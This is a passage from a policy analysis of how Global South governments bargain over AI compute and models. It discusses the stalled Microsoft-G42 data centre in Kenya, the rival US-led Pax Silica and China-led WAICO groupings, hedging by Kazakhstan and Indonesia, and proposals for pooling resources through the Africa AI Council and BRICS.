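Both views may be partly right. A Kenyan ministry that rents computing from an Emirati company gets another seller to bargain with, and perhaps better financing. But if the chips and cloud software are American, the ministry still depends on American export policy. The Middle East Institute also argues for selling chips to the Gulf, so it has a reason to stress how closely the Gulf will stick to American technology.

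A supplier and its customers share an interest in anything that gets more computing built and used, such as export licences, reliable power, fast cables and services in local languages. Their interests differ on price, who pays for idle capacity, and how easily the customer can leave. Cai and Guan want governments to insist on contracts that let them move their data and switch supplier, but a Gulf company that has just paid for a data centre would have good reason to resist such terms.

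### A Gulf project in Kenya

In May 2024, during President William Ruto's visit to Washington, Microsoft and G42 announced a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria in Kenya's Rift Valley. Tom's Hardware reports that G42 was to lead construction and Microsoft would run its cloud services there. The first phase was to cost $1 billion and open in about two years.

By September 2025 the developers had not broken ground. Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) cites officials who said that Kenya's Treasury had withheld its approval. In the spring of 2026 Ruto blamed the electricity supply, saying the data centre would need a third of the country's installed capacity of about 3,000 megawatts.

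That figure can't describe the first phase, because $1 billion would build at most 200 megawatts even at the South Centre's minimum price for the Asia-Pacific region. Ruto presumably meant the later phases, and he was also using the example to defend a plan to raise $38 billion for energy and other infrastructure. Kenya is nevertheless short of electricity. The Emirati-American campus that G42 is planning in the UAE would have a capacity of 5 gigawatts, more than all of Kenya's power stations combined.

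Money was another obstacle, and perhaps a bigger one. The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands*, which relies on reporting by Bloomberg, says that Microsoft wanted a guarantee that Kenyan public bodies would buy a set amount of capacity every year. The government would not commit to as much as Microsoft asked. Everyone involved wanted a data centre, but they could not agree on who should bear the loss if too few customers came. The guarantee would have moved that risk from the companies to Kenyan taxpayers, who would have paid for computing whether or not they needed it.

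A senior official at Kenya's information ministry insists that the plan has "not failed or withdrawn", according to PC Gamer. Whitehead (2026), in *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead*, still called it Microsoft's most stalled African project in September 2026. The companies have announced $1 billion, but it is unclear how much they have spent. Without construction, it is probably a small fraction.

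Smaller projects may suit Kenya better, according to experts in allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026). Nxtra, a subsidiary of Airtel Africa, began building a 44-megawatt data centre outside Nairobi in September 2025.

The war with Iran has given Gulf suppliers and Southern customers another reason to differ. ORF Middle East explains that strikes on Ras Laffan in Qatar disrupted supplies of helium, which chipmakers use for cooling, and contributed to a shortage of memory chips that could last into 2027. Insurance for Gulf shipping now also costs several times more. Southern customers may therefore pay more for compute, while stable countries elsewhere in the South could attract investment that would otherwise have gone to the Gulf. Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, thinks the region remains well placed.

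### What developers choose

Developers, as well as governments, decide which technology a country uses. In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, Munga (2026) reports that many African developers have turned to Chinese open-weight models, which have no per-use fee. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, developers have published more than 150,000 adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models, compared with 83,000 of Google's.

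Munga warns against reading this as support for China. The Ugandan developer of Sunflower, a model for several local languages, built it on Qwen but used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. Small Gemma models cost about the same to train but need less compute to run. They also fit on phones and can handle speech, which helps people who cannot read well.

This developer is only one example, but the reasoning probably applies widely. A bloc that told its members which country's models to use would be asking developers like this one to give up a cheaper or better tool. These developers do share an interest in keeping good open models available, whoever makes them. Gulf data-centre owners share that interest only in part, because they can earn money by hosting open models but not when a model runs on somebody's phone.

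### Can unequal states cooperate?

Sharma and Munga, both at Carnegie, think these countries can cooperate on AI. They see differences in wealth and skill as a reason to design that cooperation carefully, and they draw on two older schemes that had mixed results.

From the 1970s, Brazil's agricultural research agency, EMBRAPA, taught African partners the methods that had turned Brazil's savannah into farmland. Yields rose in some regions. Elsewhere the methods damaged the soil or used too much water, until farmers and researchers in Mozambique and Zambia developed less resource-intensive versions. India's Pan-African e-Network later linked African hospitals and universities with Indian ones for remote medicine and teaching. The network transferred some technology, but it ran late, and its top-down structure made it bureaucratic and left responsibilities unclear.

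Sharma and Munga conclude that the receiving country needs enough expertise of its own to adapt what it gets, and that each partner's job has to be clear. They recommend three pathways for AI.

One is to build on existing programmes. For example, IndiaAI could advise the Africa AI Council on buying and sharing compute. In India, private companies own the GPUs, while the government decides who may use them and subsidises up to 40 percent of the price. For start-ups that build foundation models, it covers the full price in return for a stake of about 2 to 4 percent. Sharma and Munga acknowledge that few poorer countries have the budget or bargaining power to copy this alone, so they suggest that several African countries adapt it together.

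They also want lasting "practice spaces", where the people who run such programmes can work on a shared problem. A group on compute might bring together IndiaAI, Brazil's public computing institutes and African hosts to write common purchasing guidance. One precedent is LatAm-GPT, a language model that Chile's national AI centre coordinates. More than thirty institutions from Latin America and the Caribbean have joined. They license their data for agreed uses without giving up ownership, and have assembled over 8 terabytes of it. It is not yet clear how well the model will perform.

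The remaining pathway is to pool money for shared infrastructure, through funds such as the Africa AI Fund. South Africa already lets researchers from neighbouring countries use its national supercomputing centre, a facility their own governments might never be able to afford. Such sharing is easier than joint bargaining because no country has to refuse a better offer. South Africa can share its supercomputer while Microsoft invests $329 million in Microsoft cloud services there.

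Pooling requires each government to contribute some of its own money. Sharma and Munga warn that cooperation could otherwise deepen the dependence it is meant to reduce.

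## Joining an American or a Chinese AI grouping, or neither

In 2026, the United States and China were both recruiting members for their own AI groupings. This was a harder test of joint action than sharing a supercomputer. Southern governments mostly decided separately whether to join, whereas a bloc would have decided together, or at least agreed on what to ask for in return.

### Two offers

Pax Silica began with a declaration that the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Israel and Singapore signed in December 2025. It aims to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by ITIF, a Washington technology-policy institute. The Asia Society notes that the signatories also promise to reduce "coercive dependencies", by which they clearly mean dependence on China. Bloomberg's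 *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) reports that India signed in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. India hosted the AI Impact Summit in the city that same month.

By August the declaration had 25 signatories. Twelve of them are in the Global South by the usual definition: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, India, Kazakhstan, Panama, Paraguay, the Philippines, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE. The separate AI Opportunity Statement has 35 signatories, but it only expresses a shared outlook with Washington.

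Members of Pax Silica get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects, Martina reports for Reuters in *Exclusive-US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the U.S. State Department official in charge, gave examples in IANS's *AI security* (2026), including $50 million for an AI logistics platform in Panama and an "economic security zone" in the Philippines. In its *Questions and Answers* (2026), the department told organisations applying to run an AI assistance project to plan for Panama first and other signatories later.

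Members' obligations are less clear. The declaration isn't binding, but Martina reports that Washington wants it to lead to joint projects and export controls. Members may also face local conditions. In May 2026 the head of the Philippine agency responsible for the zone's site said the Americans had asked for the zone to operate under US law and that Manila had refused. Helberg said the Americans wanted legal certainty for investors.

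Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026. It is meant to become a full international organisation based in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists its aims as international cooperation and the global governance of AI, in line with the UN Charter. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) adds joint research and more equal access.

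The first signatories included ten African and twelve Asian countries, along with Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Russia, Belarus and Serbia, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more that signed at the end of July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. On 9 November China's foreign ministry said the body had 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify the agreement.

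China is still setting up the organisation, so for now its members mostly have promises. *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* (2026), an opinion piece on a Chinese state website, cites 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years and cooperation centres for members of ASEAN, the African Union, the Arab League and BRICS. That is 1,000 places a year, or seven or eight for each member of the Group of 77. China has offered the places to developing countries in general, so a government might get some without joining WAICO. China has said little in its announcements about what members will have to pay or do.

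### Who has joined what

The table gives the memberships of ten Southern states in November 2026, as far as official announcements and press reports show them.

| | Pax Silica | WAICO | BRICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | No | Yes |
| UAE | Yes | No | Yes |
| Philippines | Yes | No | No |
| Kazakhstan | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brazil | No | Yes | Yes |
| Indonesia | No | Yes | Yes |
| South Africa | No | Yes | Yes |
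| Pakistan | No | Yes | No |
| Tanzania (LDC) | No | Yes | No |
| Saudi Arabia | No | Unclear | Unclear |

BRICS has not held together. India and the UAE took the American offer, while Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa took the Chinese one.

The two groupings also attract different kinds of country. No African state has signed the Pax Silica declaration, but at least thirteen have signed up to WAICO. Pax Silica's Southern members tend to have something the supply chain needs. India has chip designers, the UAE has capital, Chile and Argentina have lithium, and the Philippines has nickel. WAICO seems to require much less of its members. A country like Togo or Tanzania may never have had an American offer, so signing up to WAICO may not have meant choosing China over the United States.

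Regional organisations have done no better than BRICS. CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore's position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026) reports that ASEAN has no position on either grouping, so Singapore, a founding signatory of Pax Silica, was considering an invitation to WAICO on its own. Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar were already founding members, according to Sun Media's *Singapore Considers Joining China-Led AI Organisation* (2026), a Taiwanese press summary. With Brunei and Vietnam, seven of ASEAN's eleven members are in WAICO, and two are in Pax Silica. ASEAN did not negotiate terms for the seven, though their making the same choice could look like coordination.

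WAICO could itself be seen as the Southern bloc, since most of its members are developing countries and it promises them a part in writing the rules. It might help them put pressure on Washington, but it is unlikely to get them better terms from China, which founded and hosts it and is one of the main sellers of AI.

### The American warning

Reuters saw a draft letter in August 2026 in which the State Department told the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement to choose. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," officials wrote. They added that signing the Pax Silica declaration was a commitment that a country could not combine with membership of initiatives with conflicting expectations. The letter did not name China. Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it or whether officials would change it first.

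The department said much the same publicly in October. It warned that countries could not be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general, according to Associated Press' *As the US and China divide the world into AI blocs* (2026). The word "substantively" leaves room for some involvement. A country that signs WAICO's agreement and sends a junior diplomat to meetings might pass, while one that adopts its technical standards might not. Washington would decide what counts as substantive, which gives it a reason to keep the wording vague.

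### Kazakhstan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia

The warning matters most to Kazakhstan, the only country Reuters knew to be in both groupings in August. Zhaslan Madiyev, its minister for AI, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 25 June. Three weeks later he was in Shanghai for the signing of WAICO's founding agreement.

The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026) openly states what the country hopes to gain from the American side. Kazakhstan has critical minerals, energy and a position between Europe and Asia. It wants to process its raw materials instead of exporting them, and to make parts for batteries and semiconductors. It also hopes for data centres, access to computing and help with training engineers. It wants WAICO to give it a voice in setting regional and global standards, according to the Associated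 Press.

Kazakhstan has large investments at stake with both the United States and China. In 2026 its government signed an investment deal involving the American chipmaker Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, for a "data centre valley". Local officials put Chinese direct investment at a record $2.8 billion in 2025. These figures aren't comparable, since the first is a ceiling on future spending and the second is money that has arrived, but a government would not want to lose either investment. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat now at Harvard, called the country's position "very precarious" and said that Kazakhs don't want a binary choice.

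So far Kazakhstan has faced no visible penalty for belonging to both groupings, probably because it has minerals and the United States wants sources that China does not control. If Washington does make an exception for Kazakhstan, a country without minerals won't be able to use it as a precedent.

Indonesia wants the same arrangement. It has nickel and copper, and has joined WAICO but not Pax Silica. "We should be able to be part of both," said Mari Pangestu, vice-chair of its National Economic Council, in the Associated Press report.

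Saudi Arabia hedges by using both Chinese and American technology. Its AI company, HUMAIN, unveiled a platform in September that runs on a Chinese open model, and the kingdom has a deal with Nvidia for advanced chips. It has not signed the Pax Silica declaration. A customer as rich as Saudi Arabia may not need to join either grouping while suppliers from both countries want its business.

### Digital non-alignment

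Some writers want to turn this sort of hedging into a common policy of digital non-alignment. The name comes from the Non-Aligned Movement, which held its first summit in Belgrade in 1961. Its members, many of them newly independent, refused to join the American or the Soviet military camp, but they could still lean toward one. Cuba, a founding member, accepted Soviet missiles in 1962, and India signed a friendship treaty with Moscow in 1971. The movement gave its members a common voice, but they generally negotiated their own arms purchases and aid.

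Modern Diplomacy's *Digital Cold War*, by the Indonesian digital-business specialist Tuhu Nugraha, argues for a digital version of non-alignment. Nugraha starts from Manus, a Singapore-based company that makes AI agents. Meta bought it in December 2025, and months later China forced Meta to undo the purchase because of the company's Chinese roots. Nugraha concludes that a country can host an AI company without controlling it. A country can also stay neutral in its diplomacy while its banks and hospitals run entirely on one power's technology.

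He wants governments to begin by mapping which clouds, models and security companies their public services depend on. He also wants them to train regulators and company boards, and then bargain as a group with the big suppliers over things such as audits, procurement standards and control of data. The easy-exit contracts that Cai and Guan want would fit well with this, as would shared regional computing centres.

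Most of these measures don't need a movement. A ministry can split its cloud contracts between two companies and insist on an exit clause without consulting other governments. Nugraha concedes that outsiders can exploit the South's split between suppliers, and he proposes starting with shared vulnerabilities instead of political unity. That is sensible, but it makes his proposal closer to issue-based coordination than to the movement in his title.

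A real movement would have to oppose the American warning together. The twelve Southern signatories make up nearly half of Pax Silica, and if they all told Washington that they would not accept a ban on joining WAICO, Kazakhstan would be much safer. But India and the UAE have little apparent reason to risk their access to American chips to defend membership of WAICO, which neither has joined.

### How long can hedging last?

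Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four strategies for countries that want more control over AI. They can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with one of the superpowers, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries. The paper treats some dependence on the United States and China as unavoidable but argues that countries can still decide how they use the technology.

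Sharing sovereignty is the only one of these options that requires a group. Kazakhstan is trying both to specialise in minerals and to hedge, while the UAE mostly aligns. Many Southern governments would probably prefer to combine aligning with hedging, but the American warning makes that riskier.

Kyle Chan of Brookings is more optimistic about countries in the middle. He told the Associated Press that China has to court third countries to build a coalition, whereas the United States already has a network of allies, and that this gives power to "swing countries". The argument works well for Kazakhstan or Indonesia but less well for the South as a whole, because swing countries compete with each other. Indonesia and the Philippines are the world's two largest producers of mined nickel, and together they could ask a great deal of anyone who needs it. Instead they have joined opposite groupings,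 and each hopes to attract the factories.

In the Carnegie article *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy argue that the right strategy for a middle power depends on how fast the best AI improves and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. They combine fast or slow progress with a large or small gap to produce four scenarios, which they call Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

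In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap between the best models and the alternatives is large. A few American companies have systems that nobody else can copy, and the US government decides who may use them, as it briefly did with Mythos in June 2026. Threatening to switch to Chinese models would carry little weight, because those models would be much worse. If the gap is small, a country that loses American favour can still get nearly everything it needs. Hedging should therefore last about as long as the alternatives stay close to the best models.

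China could shorten that period as well. Martina reports that Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models. A government that relies on Chinese open-weight models could keep the ones it has downloaded but might not get their successors.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues at Carnegie advise governments to look for leverage at a chokepoint in the supply chain. They think such leverage is valuable in almost every scenario. Taiwan has a chokepoint in chipmaking. Some countries in the Global South might build one from minerals or cheap energy, but most of the least developed countries have nothing comparable, so the advice gives them a reason to pool what they have.

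### Pooling as a third option

Schoemaker, who directs a digital-governance lab at the Geneva Graduate Institute, thinks the debate about choosing sides is a trap. Within two weeks in July 2026, governments heard about the UN's Global Dialogue, China's new organisation, and a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for an American standards body funded by AI companies. Pax Silica was already recruiting members. A poor country presented with these options sees a choice between patrons and may forget to ask whether it needs one.

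Schoemaker proposes instead that countries pool their money, computing and purchases until they are big enough to bargain. The model is CERN, the European physics laboratory, which no single member could justify alone. In November 2025 Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, set up the Africa AI Council to pool its members' resources. The council builds on a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, announced in Kigali earlier that year. Supporters hope Africa can negotiate as one digital market instead of as more than fifty countries.

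This is the closest thing in the AI debate to a plan for real joint action. The fund would be about 75 times what African AI start-ups have raised since 2019, but Schoemaker admits that it is "far more announced than disbursed". Until the money arrives, suppliers have little reason to treat the council differently from a single government.

The plan also relies on a forecast that open models will stay good enough to build on and expertise will keep spreading. Schoemaker acknowledges that pooling makes most sense under these conditions. In Carnegie's "Chokepoint World" scenario, even a united Africa would have to ask Washington for the best systems, though it would be a more attractive customer than a small country such as Togo would be alone.

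Joining WAICO doesn't prevent a country from pooling resources with others, and many African governments may well do both, taking Chinese training places while trying to buy chips together. But separate deals with China or American companies could meet their most urgent needs first and leave them less willing to pay into a common fund.

### Does BRICS offer an alternative?

BRICS already has some of what the African plan lacks, including large economies and a development bank. *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, an article from the South African Institute of International Affairs, argues that BRICS members won't agree on common rules for AI because each regulates to suit its own capacities. It describes collective bargaining as more realistic and recommends that BRICS steer its New Development Bank towards shared computing and joint access to chips.

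The article is sceptical about declarations, noting that the New Delhi Declaration, WAICO and the BRICS understanding on the data economy have made more room for alternative rules, but that none "has added a chip fabricator or a megawatt". The United States and China host about 86 percent of the world's data-centre capacity, and Africa about 1 percent. South Africa, the most vocal supporter of inclusive governance in BRICS, has the least computing power of any member.

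China's open-weight models give other members some independence from Washington, which can't switch off a model that a government has already downloaded. SAIIA notes that Malaysia built its national AI programme on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But a government still needs chips and data centres to run the model, and usually depends on someone else for them. The model also carries assumptions from the place where its developers trained it. Chinese companies have also begun to keep their best systems to themselves.

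SAIIA does not discuss who would sell chips to BRICS members if they sought access jointly. The United States is unlikely to supply advanced chips to a group that includes China, Russia and Iran. If BRICS bought from China instead, the other members would depend on a fellow member, and India and the UAE would endanger the American supplies they joined Pax Silica to secure. A smaller group, such as Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia, could buy together more easily. But all three have already joined WAICO, so an American seller might want to know how deeply they were involved in it.
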